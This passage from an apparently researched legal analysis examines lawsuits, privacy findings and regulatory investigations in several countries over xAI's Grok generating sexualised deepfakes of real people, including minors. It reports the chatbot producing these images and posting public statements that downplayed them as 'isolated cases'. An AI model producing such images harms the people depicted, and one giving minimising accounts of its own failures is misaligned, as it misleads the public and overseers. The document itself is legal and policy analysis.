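Some of Baltimore's other evidence looks weak. The most specific promise in the complaint is that Grok's spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". The city took it from a page at a web address that X and xAI don't normally use. If somebody else wrote the page, the promise proves nothing about xAI. The city also treats posts by Grok's account at the start of January as an admission by the company, though the chatbot probably generated them. One post mentioned "lapses in safeguards", and another called the pictures of minors "isolated cases".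 The city might do better to argue that the second post was itself a misleading statement that the company published to consumers through its own product.

xAI's marketing both helps and hurts the states. Virginia points out that xAI advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. This suggests that the weak safeguards were deliberate, but it also means that consumers had some warning that Grok was permissive. A customer who expects rude jokes or adult content still has no reason to expect Grok to undress her own holiday photograph.

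Oregon sued in Multnomah County Circuit Court under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, according to Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). The Oregon Supreme Court made such cases easier to prove in 2023, when it held in a dispute over energy drinks that the state need not show that a false claim mattered to customers' decisions to buy.

Rankin notes that both states' complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations. The states will need internal documents to prove what the companies knew when they made their statements.

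### What counts as one violation?

Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. It also wants a court order against further violations and the surrender of any "ill-gotten gains". Oregon makes similar requests, including for the profits from the tool, as Nanguneri (2026) reports in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized*.

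The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts:

maximum penalty = number of wilful violations × $2,500

Baltimore's complaint cites 104 million X users in the United States, about 31% of the population. The same share of Virginia's 8.8 million people would be about 2.7 million. The number of false statements used in the table is an assumption.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
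|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 5 | $12,500 |
| Each day between X's 14 January announcement and the suit | 313 | $782,500 |
| Each Virginian who uses X | 2,700,000 | $6.75 billion |

Virginia seems to want something close to what the last row describes. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general accuses the companies of misleading millions of Virginians.

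Courts elsewhere have accepted large counts of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants, letting the state count individual deceptive communications, such as brochures, at $1,250 each. A Virginia judge need not follow that ruling and can award less than the maximum, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. The penalty therefore seems unlikely to be as low as $12,500 or as high as billions of dollars.

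Oregon's statute allows penalties of up to $25,000 per wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was illegal. A week before the Grok suit, the state announced a $2.035 billion action against OpenAI over risks to children (Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026)). Reaching that sum would take 81,400 violations at the maximum rate.

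### Baltimore, California and the joint letter

Baltimore sued X, two xAI companies and SpaceX on 24 March under its own Consumer Protection Ordinance. The city wants the maximum penalty for each violation, changes to Grok's design and marketing, restitution, and the companies' profits. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better when they allege violations of state consumer law instead of relying only on local statutes. The distinction may matter less here because the ordinance uses the state's definitions.

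By late May the case had moved to federal court (Mathur-Ashton, *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court*, 2026). It may not stay there, since in November 2025 a federal judge sent the city's suit against sports-betting companies, brought under the same ordinance, back to state court (The Daily Record, *Baltimore’s lawsuit against DraftKings sent back to state court*, 2025). No court appears to have ruled on the substance of the Grok case.

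California acted sooner but has not gone as far. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. The company had until 20 January to confirm that it had stopped, and had to preserve relevant documents (Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General issued cease and desist demand to xAI*). Bonta relied partly on a state law against deepfake pornography that had taken effect only two weeks earlier (The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026)). The investigation was still open in mid-February (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)), and California does not seem to have sued over Grok.

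In late January, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. They asked how it would stop Grok from producing non-consensual sexual images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a law firm's summary, says the attorneys general accepted that other AI services had similar problems but thought Grok deserved special attention because it made the images so easy to produce and publish.

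A letter like this cannot force a company to do anything, but it can help a later lawsuit. Under Virginia's statute, for instance, the state can support a claim of wilfulness by showing that the company continued a practice after the attorney general had formally notified it that the practice was illegal.

### Are the people in the pictures consumers?

Consumer law protects people in their dealings with businesses, but many of the people Grok undressed in images had no dealings with X or xAI. Suppose a boy uploads a classmate's school photograph to Grok's app. The girl has bought nothing and has probably never read xAI's policies, so the company did not deceive her. She is also not a "customer", the word Oregon's statute uses in its examples of unconscionable tactics.

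The states answer that X's own users are victims too. Virginia's attorney general said the suit was for the millions of Virginians with X accounts, according to the Oregon Department of Justice. Baltimore argues that X promised its users a service free of such material, then exposed them to it and put their own photographs at risk. The city estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have accounts, although the figures it cites give about 174,000. Some account holders may not have logged in that month or seen any of the pictures.

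This answer is probably enough for the cases to proceed, and it covers many of the women whom strangers targeted on X, since they were often users too. But it makes the cases mainly about users' unwanted exposure to sexual pictures, which is a much less serious injury than being the person in them.

A better answer comes from *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals case about a website that let customers create and send cheques. Fraudsters entered other people's bank details, and the site produced the cheques without properly checking who owned the accounts. The company said its users had committed the fraud, but the court held that the company's own conduct was unfair because it had created and delivered the cheques and had good reason to know about the fraud. The victims had typically never used the site. Grok closely resembles that website because a user supplies someone else's photograph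 and the company's software makes and delivers the harmful image.

Maryland courts give weight to federal decisions on unfairness, so Baltimore can rely on *Neovi*. The city has already alleged that people cannot avoid the harm because Grok can make pictures of them without their knowledge. Virginia cannot easily rely on the case, because its statute has no general ban on unfairness. Baltimore's suit therefore seems the better way to protect non-users, even though Virginia's may produce the larger penalty.

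These suits would do little to compensate the people in the pictures. In Virginia, the penalties go to a state fund for public schools. Restitution usually returns money that customers paid, and most of the victims paid nothing.

### Why editing a photograph is processing personal data

Privacy law protects the person whom the information is about, even if that person has never used Grok. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A photograph of a recognisable face qualifies. The GDPR's definition of "processing" covers almost anything a company does with the data, expressly including collecting, altering and disclosing it. When somebody has Grok edit a photograph of a woman, the company's servers receive the picture, alter it and pass on the result, and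 the company needs a legal basis for each step.

False information about a person can be personal data under the GDPR, because the regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and that requirement would make no sense otherwise. This answers the objection the developer might raise, that the body in the picture is invented and so reveals nothing about the woman shown.

A harder question is whether the company or the user is responsible. The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal purposes, but its preamble says it still applies to businesses that provide the means for that processing. In *Russmedia* (2025), an unknown person had posted an online advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included photographs of her. The EU's highest court held that the website's operator was also responsible for the data and should have checked such advertisements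 before publishing them. The argument for holding X and xAI responsible looks stronger, because their software also made the pictures.

Privacy law does not cover a sexual image of a child who does not exist, because no identifiable person is involved. It also works poorly against a developer whose model people run on their own computers, because the developer never receives the photographs they give the model.

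### Canada's finding against X and xAI

The most detailed official decision on Grok so far is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published on 11 June. The Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that both companies had broken PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, in two ways.

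The first concerned consent. Dufresne found that a deepfake of a real person is that person's information even if it is inaccurate. A company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, or if its use would be unexpected or could seriously harm people. Sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions. The companies admitted they had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted. They argued that users were responsible because users decided what to generate, for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. Dufresne replied that the companies collected the photographs and ran the tool as a business.

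Dufresne also found that the practice failed a separate requirement of PIPEDA, that a reasonable person would consider it appropriate. The companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but they could have built in stronger safeguards before releasing it, at a comparable cost. He accepted that checking the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on a service like X, but he did not excuse the companies on that ground because they had created the difficulty themselves. If they could not check consent, they had to stop the tool from making such pictures.

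The report also contains evidence that may matter in other cases. The companies said they became aware of the problem on 28 December and began their crisis procedure that day, three days before Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini. They introduced their main technical restrictions on 8 January. Until this report, the best evidence about 28 December was an apology that the chatbot had generated.

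xAI had also written a privacy assessment that mentioned the risk of people using Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation, but it rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach existing features. Dufresne disagreed, because that account published its pictures to everyone who could see the thread. For a state that wants to prove foreseeable harm, the assessment is useful. A criminal prosecutor would find it less helpful, since it suggests that the company underestimated the danger.

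Dufresne recommended that the companies:

- suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked;
- set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products;
- pay for a yearly independent audit of the safeguards;
- prove that they regularly look for deepfakes that get through; and
- report on their plans for clearer warnings and better assessments before release.

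The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend the tool, but they agreed to the other four recommendations and promised quarterly reports. Dufresne classed the complaint as well-founded and unresolved, because the companies had described new safeguards without showing that they worked.

Samra, a Canadian lawyer, reads the finding as a warning that developers may be held responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. That seems right, but the finding is not a court judgment, and the Commissioner cannot impose fines or issue binding orders under PIPEDA. Dufresne used the case to ask for both powers. For now, he would have to go to the Federal Court for a binding order. His office did so against Facebook and won on appeal more than five years after its finding.

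### The British and Irish investigations

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened formal investigations into X's Dublin company and xAI on 3 February 2026. It is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU, announced an inquiry on 17 February. Neither regulator appears to have published a decision.

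The Irish regulator is investigating whether the Dublin company had a legal basis for the processing, designed the service to protect personal data, and assessed the risks beforehand. The GDPR requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. If the companies' European paperwork resembles what they showed Dufresne, a breach of this requirement may be the easiest to prove, because the regulator would only need to compare the documents with the product. Unlike Dufresne, both regulators can impose fines, which can reach 4% of a group's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches.

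### Suing for misuse of private information

People in England can also sue for misuse of private information, as Jess Asato, a Labour MP, has done over Grok. A claimant must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. The court then weighs her privacy against the other side's freedom of expression. Politicians have to tolerate a lot of mockery, but a sexualised picture contributes little to political debate.

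xAI could argue that a fake picture contains no private information, especially if the original photograph was public. The Court of Appeal weakened that argument in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), holding that information can be private whether or not it is true. The company could also say that the user was the one who misused it. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court held that a retailer had not misused customers' information merely by failing to protect it from hackers, because the claim requires some positive act by the defendant. Grok's generation and posting of a picture looks like such an act.

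This claim avoids the main difficulty with product liability because the claimant does not need a diagnosed illness. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a phone-hacking case, the Court of Appeal approved compensation for the loss of privacy itself. The student whose picture strangers edited could therefore have a good claim in England even if she was only angry and embarrassed.

Suing is expensive, however, and the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs. English law also makes it hard for claimants to share that risk. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a data-protection claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because each person's damage needed separate proof. Most of the people in Grok's pictures would probably have to sue individually.

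## What can regulators and police compel an AI company to disclose or stop?

A victim, state or prosecutor who takes xAI to court will need evidence that is mostly on the company's computers. Researchers could count the pictures that the @Grok account posted publicly, but they could not see the private edits, the requests that Grok refused or what employees wrote to each other at the time. Some public authorities can demand such records, and a few can also order a company to change or suspend a service.

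### The evidence that would settle liability

The logs are probably the most useful records. A complete entry would contain the user's request, the uploaded photograph, the finished picture, the account, the time and any safety classifier score. From a random sample of entries, investigators could estimate how many pictures met the legal definition of CSAM, which nobody outside the company has been able to do. The company said in November that its system's classifiers check every picture, and investigators could find out whether they were doing so in early January. An entry showing that a classifier had flagged a picture as depicting a sexualised child, and that the account posted it anyway, would be very damaging.

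Dated versions of Grok's system instructions would show when "assume good intent" was in force, and whether anybody reconsidered it after 28 December, when the companies say they learned of the problem. Pre-release test results would show what staff expected the image tool to do. A list of the training files, with the results of any scan, would be strong evidence of whether xAI held abuse images.

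Internal messages matter most in a criminal case, because the main offences require knowledge and logs of what the software did don't show what anyone at the company understood. A regulator enforcing safety duties often doesn't need those messages.

Companies routinely delete old logs, partly because privacy law prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary. Investigators therefore often start by ordering a company to preserve evidence. In January, for example, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

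### What Ofcom can demand from X

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services where users share content with each other, including X. These services must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) gives March 2025 as the date these duties took effect, so they applied throughout the Grok surge.

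Ofcom judges whether a company's systems were adequate, so it does not have to prove that anyone at X knew about a particular picture. The easiest breach to check may be procedural. A service has to update its risk assessment before making a significant change, and X gave its users a new image-editing tool at the end of December, so Ofcom would check whether X had a suitable written assessment of the tool by then.

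Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, and xAI sent an answer the same day. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X's Dublin company and began sending legally binding requests for information the following week.

Ofcom can send such a request without a court order or proof of wrongdoing, as long as it needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate. The Act also lets Ofcom require a company to demonstrate its systems, or run a test on them, while officials watch remotely. Ofcom can send requests to other businesses that appear to hold relevant information, so it can question xAI without investigating it.

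Ofcom can fine a company that answers late, incompletely or not at all. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a binding request. A company with incriminating documents might therefore prefer to stay silent, although the maximum fine is the same for both failures. Withholding or falsifying the information is also a crime, and prosecutors can in some cases charge a senior manager with it.

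If Ofcom decides that X broke its duties, it can order specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom has had trouble collecting its fines. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director Griffiths (2026) counted 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the others are small firms based abroad. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more readily, since they usually have British assets that a court can seize.

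### Why Ofcom did not block X

For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures under the Act. The court can order internet providers to block UK access to a site, or advertisers and payment companies to stop working with it. The court must be satisfied that the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

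Ofcom does not appear to have applied for such an order against X. It would have had to show that X was still in breach, and X announced its restrictions on 14 January, two days after the investigation began. Interim orders exist for urgent cases, but Griffiths explains that they require nearly as much evidence as full ones. Ofcom also cannot impose a temporary restriction itself, though Griffiths suggested that Parliament might give it that power.

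Blocking X would also have raised a proportionality problem, because it would have cut off millions of people from a news and discussion service over one feature. An order to payment companies might have been easier to justify, since X had just put the @Grok account's image tool behind a subscription, but it would not have affected the free ways to generate images with Grok.

### The gap around the standalone Grok service

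The investigation covers pictures on X, including those the @Grok account posted. It does not cover what people generated in Grok's own app and on its website, where researchers found the most explicit material. On 3 February Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service".

This is because the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content apply to material that users share with each other or find through a search service. They don't cover a picture that a chatbot generates for one person without searching the internet. A separate part of the Act requires services that publish pornography to check that their users are adults.

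As a result, if somebody used the Grok app to generate a sexual image of a child and kept it private, the Act's only relevant requirement would be to check that the user was over 18. The criminal law would still apply to the user, and possibly to the company, but Ofcom does not enforce it.

Ofcom's statement was about creating images, but Ofcom may have more power over sharing them. According to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, Ofcom had earlier advised that a chatbot counts as a user-to-user service if people can share its output with other users. Grok's website let people share their results, and AI Forensics found hundreds of them through Google. Ofcom could arguably apply the duties on illegal content to those shared pictures. In February it was instead considering an investigation into whether xAI checked the ages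 of people who could generate pornography, but it does not appear to have opened one.

### Ofcom narrows its investigation

On 14 October Ofcom dropped the part of its case against X that assessed whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content. It made no findings on those duties and said it might return to them if new information came to light. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without verifying their age, under specific conditions not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed this when Ofcom raised it.

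This is of limited help to X, because the duties on illegal content matter most for Grok's pictures, and X's compliance with them is still under investigation. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied. But Ofcom itself said it was still gathering evidence on whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law.

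If Ofcom finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. As of 5 December, almost 11 months after opening the investigation, it does not appear to have issued a provisional notice.

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content. They must assess these risks every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on them.

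To gather evidence, the Commission can demand documents, inspect offices and interview people who consent. It can also require a platform to give it access to databases and algorithms and explain how they work. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for supplying misleading information or refusing an inspection, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

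The Commission can also impose interim measures without going to court, which Ofcom cannot do. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence suggests at first sight that the platform has broken the law. The Commission could probably have met both conditions in the first week of January, when the @Grok account was posting hundreds of thousands of pictures a day. By the time it opened proceedings, X had restricted the account and the urgency was harder to show. The Commission does not appear to have imposed any interim measures on Grok.

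X's own risk assessments may be the best public evidence against it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of the three annual reports X has published mentions Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". xAI had similarly given a "low" rating to the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes, in a privacy assessment that Canada's regulator obtained. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

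X might reply that Grok is a separate service that it did not have to assess. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system", the law's term for other systems that a platform must assess. This seems clearly right for the @Grok account, which posts in X's threads, and for the editing button, but it is less obvious for Grok's separate website. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle about the website too, its case could cover some of the private pictures that Ofcom's cannot.

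The case was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared. In July the Commission approved X's plan to correct breaches of the Digital Services Act (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026), but the plan seems to follow from an earlier case about verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. That case took two years, from December 2023 to a €120 million fine in December 2025.

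Cases about systemic risk can be even slower. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns whether Meta properly assessed and reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission opened those proceedings in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings 31 months later, on 3 December 2026. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in August 2028. X could then inspect the file and reply before the Commission decided on a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

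### The French criminal investigation

France is investigating X and xAI under criminal law, which gives the authorities stronger powers but requires them to prove more. The case began in January 2025, a year before the Grok surge, after a member of parliament complained that X's algorithm was distorting political debate. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how prosecutors widened the case in November 2025 to cover Grok posts that questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. On 2 January 2026, prosecutors confirmed they would also investigate the sexual deepfakes.

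In July 2025, X said it had refused a request from the French authorities for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about all posts. French law sets a small fine for refusing a written demand of this kind, at €3,750 for an individual and up to €18,750 for a company.

A search is much harder to refuse, because French police can search premises without the owner's consent during a preliminary investigation if a judge authorises it. On 3 February the police, with Europol present, searched X's Paris office. X called the search "staged" and denied any wrongdoing. The authorities have not published what they found. The office's files may show what French staff reported to headquarters, but the engineers who built Grok, and most of their messages, are probably in the United States.

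Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to "voluntary interviews" in Paris on 20 April, where they could explain their position and any plans to comply with French law (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*). Neither attended. Prosecutors "noted the absence of those summoned", according to DW, and continued the investigation.

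Musk probably risked little by staying away, though going might not have been risky either. French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris in 2024. According to Lawfare, there was no real chance that they would have arrested Musk, because Durov is a French citizen while Musk is an American with his government's support.

On 6 May the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. The Hendrix timeline includes a translation of the prosecutor's statement, which lists nine groups of suspected offences. Two directly concern sexual images:

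- complicity in possessing sexual images of minors, and distributing or offering them as part of an organised group;
- distributing sexual content made with an algorithm that shows a person without their consent.

The other alleged offences include unlawful collection of personal data, manipulation of a data-processing system, running a platform to enable illegal transactions, and Holocaust denial. For possession, the prosecutor alleged "complicity", and so does not have to prove that the companies were the main offenders.

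She asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. This status is roughly like preliminary charges and requires serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in an offence. If those named do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect as formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). A warrant would not bring Musk to Paris from Texas, but it could make travel in Europe risky for him.

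The judges do not appear to have announced a decision. In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out on 2 September (Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

### Getting evidence out of the United States

French police have no authority to search an office in California. They have to ask the US Justice Department for help under a treaty between the two countries, and the department can refuse if helping would harm essential American interests.

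The department appears to have refused. In April the Wall Street Journal described a two-page letter in which the department accused France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas", contrary to the First Amendment. *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter. But according to Brussels Signal (2026), an xAI official publicly thanked the department for rejecting the request, so there is little reason to doubt that the letter exists.

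The department's free-speech argument is reasonable for the complaints about X's algorithm and for Holocaust denial, which the First Amendment generally protects. It does not work for CSAM, which is also a crime in the United States. France put all of these matters into one file, which made it easier for the department to refuse everything. A separate request limited to CSAM would have been harder to refuse.

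Meanwhile, France had been sending information the other way. In March Brousse's section sent two reports to American authorities, one to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to Petrequin, the reports suggested that somebody may have deliberately orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing in June. The public evidence for this serious accusation is thin. The surge in use benefited the companies, but that does not show that they planned it. French authorities had also shared parts of the file with the attorneys general of California and New York, according to Brussels Signal.

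Investigators in Europe have some ways to obtain evidence without going through the Justice Department, but each covers only some of the evidence. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let judges and prosecutors in one member state order an online service's representative in another to hand over user data, normally within 10 days, wherever the company stores it. A French judge could use it to obtain a user's messages from X's Dublin company. Whether the regulation covers conversations in the Grok app is less clear, and it is not designed for obtaining messages between employees.

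British police can send some orders directly to American providers under a 2019 agreement between the two governments, which took effect in October 2022. The agreement covers serious crimes, but the police may not use it to target Americans or people in the United States. For example, it could help them identify a man in Leeds who made CSAM with Grok, but they could not use it to read a California engineer's email.

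Foreign courts and other interested parties can also apply directly to an American federal judge for documents under a US law, section 1782. The Supreme Court interpreted that law broadly in *Intel v. AMD* (2004), in which AMD sought Intel's documents for a complaint to the European Commission. The judge can refuse the request, but doesn't need the Justice Department's permission to grant it. This may be the best way to get xAI's internal messages, although nobody appears to have tried it in the French case.

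### What American authorities can compel

Federal prosecutors could get most of the evidence without any of these difficulties. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring serious federal charges, can subpoena documents and testimony without probable cause. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a court can reject a grand jury subpoena as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material sought will be relevant. A corporation cannot refuse to comply by claiming that its documents would incriminate it, and a judge can punish refusal as contempt of court.

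A subpoena could therefore cover xAI's test results, training records and internal messages. Prosecutors would generally need a search warrant, which does require probable cause, to obtain the contents of users' private conversations. Grand juries work in secret, so the lack of public reports does not prove that none is investigating xAI.

State attorneys general have a similar tool called a civil investigative demand, which they can use before filing a lawsuit. To issue one, Virginia's attorney general needs reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken, is breaking or is about to break the consumer-protection statute. Oregon's attorney general can send a demand to anybody who seems to have relevant information. If the recipient refuses, the state has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

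A recipient can also ask a court to set the demand aside. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Texas demand, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for critical reporting about X. xAI could also make a free-speech argument, but it would have trouble showing that questions about CSAM were retaliation for its opinions.

It is not publicly known whether Virginia or Oregon sent such demands. Their complaints rely heavily on journalists' work, which suggests that the states either had few internal company documents or could not quote the ones they had. Now that they have sued, they can request documents and question employees under oath. If a company destroys relevant evidence during a lawsuit, the court can penalise it, for example by instructing the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

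To stop a product, a state has to persuade a judge to issue an injunction. To get one before trial, the state usually has to show that it is likely to win. California's January letter demanded that xAI stop, but xAI would have faced a penalty only if the state had then gone to court and won.

### Reports that police could not use

In the United States, companies must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC through its CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes the reports on to the police. The authorities therefore get some evidence without having to ask for it.

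According to Oregon's figures, more than 121,500 of the reports xAI has filed since the start of 2025, about nine in ten, initially lacked the information investigators needed. If an analyst spent 10 minutes per report tracking down the missing details, the work would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly 10 years for one full-time employee.

Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026) makes a stronger allegation, that the missing information kept the centre from acting in 90% of cases. The other account uses the word "initially", so xAI may have supplied more later, which would make the figure less bad. Even so, delay can ruin a case, because internet providers often keep records of who used an IP address for only a few months.

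A report usually needs the image, the account details and an IP address to be useful. It is more useful if it also says whether an employee looked at the image. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. xAI's classifiers presumably flag many pictures that nobody has viewed, so police who receive an incomplete report may need a warrant to find out what the report is about.

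The figures in xAI's lawsuit against Harwood are more favourable, at about one arrest for every 300 reports in 2026. This ratio is not a good measure of report quality, because arrests can come long after a report and one suspect can generate hundreds of images. But the company can't cite the number of reports as proof of good cooperation if nine out of ten lacked the information police needed.

Since 2024, a company that files a report has had to preserve the report's contents for a year. For the reports from the surge, that year ends this month and next. The lawsuits and other preservation demands probably require xAI to keep much of the material longer, but investigators who have not yet requested it should do so soon.

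### Three countries that blocked Grok first

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, while the @Grok account was still making sexualised pictures for paying users. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines a few days later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and thought their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse. Indonesian ministers called the images a serious violation of human rights, according to Simmons & Simmons.

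The table compares these blocks with the slower routes, counting from 31 December, when the surge began.

| Authority | Early formal step | Days after 31 December | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | 10 | Access restored |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | 11 | Access restored |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation | 12 | No provisional notice announced |
| European Commission | Opened proceedings | 26 | No preliminary findings announced |
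| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's office | 34 | Judges investigating |
| Virginia and Oregon | Filed lawsuits | 327 | No ruling on liability |

Ofcom opened its investigation only a day after Malaysia's block, but it has to gather evidence, hear the company's side and go to court before anyone blocks a site. Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off access first and argue about the law later. Ofcom's extra steps protect lawful speech, because a government that can block an image generator in a day can block a newspaper just as quickly. Human-rights groups had criticised Indonesia's internet-blocking rules for that reason well before the Grok case.

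The blocks were also easy to get around. People could use a VPN to appear to be in another country, and a block on Grok's website does not remove the @Grok account from X. A block also does not give investigators any logs or internal messages.

The blocks gave the three governments leverage. They restored access within about a month, after the company had promised better safeguards. By then X had restricted the @Grok account everywhere, but many other countries were also investigating it or threatening action, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed.

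## Is existing law enough?

Almost a year after the surge, no court or regulator appears to have fined xAI or X over Grok's pictures. Some people conclude that governments need new laws, and others that they should use the ones they have. The two sides often talk past each other, because "existing law is enough" can mean three different things:

- making or sharing the pictures is already illegal;
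- the developer can be liable for them, as well as the user;
- authorities and courts will act soon enough to limit the harm.

### The case for relying on existing law

FIRE wants legislators to check whether existing law already covers the conduct before they write a new statute, and thinks it does in many of the Grok cases. A new law on AI images would regulate speech, and a broad one could deter people from making lawful pictures. FIRE would rather rely on prosecutions, private lawsuits and public pressure on xAI.

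FIRE mainly defends the claim that the pictures are already illegal. It is more cautious about developers' liability, saying that victims could win damages from them only "in limited cases". It doesn't predict how quickly existing law would work, and it accepts that the law will never fully prevent abuse. FIRE also considers a company's bad design decisions much less dangerous than broad government power over speech. Someone who agrees might oppose new laws even if the old ones had large gaps.

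ITIF also says that much of the conduct is already illegal, but it goes further on the developer's responsibility. When a chatbot generates a picture and posts it publicly, ITIF thinks the service should be responsible for whether the picture is legal. It takes a different view when a user makes a picture with a tool and then decides whether to share it. On that view, xAI would be responsible for what the @Grok account posted, while users would bear most of the responsibility for pictures from the private app. ITIF accepts that legislators should close gaps in the law, but it opposes AI-specific rules because they would treat equally harmful fakes differently depending on the software used to make them.

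Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the non-profit DiploFoundation, argues more generally in CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* that law governs people and companies, whatever tools they use, and that those who develop or profit from a technology should bear responsibility for the harm it causes. Courts applied old rules to the internet, and he expects them to do the same with AI. This supports the claim that the developer can be liable, with one large exception, Section 230, which he says shields companies from liability for AI-generated harms and should be revised.

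That would be a new law, and it may be unnecessary. No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers an image generator, and the section's wording suggests that it does not. If the courts agree, Kurbalija's case for relying on existing law is stronger than he makes it.

None of the three argues that enforcement will come soon enough. ITIF asks governments to give police more training and resources, and Kurbalija says existing laws are enough "if we enforce them". Slow enforcement is therefore a fair reason to criticize governments, but it doesn't refute any of the three.

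### The case for new rules

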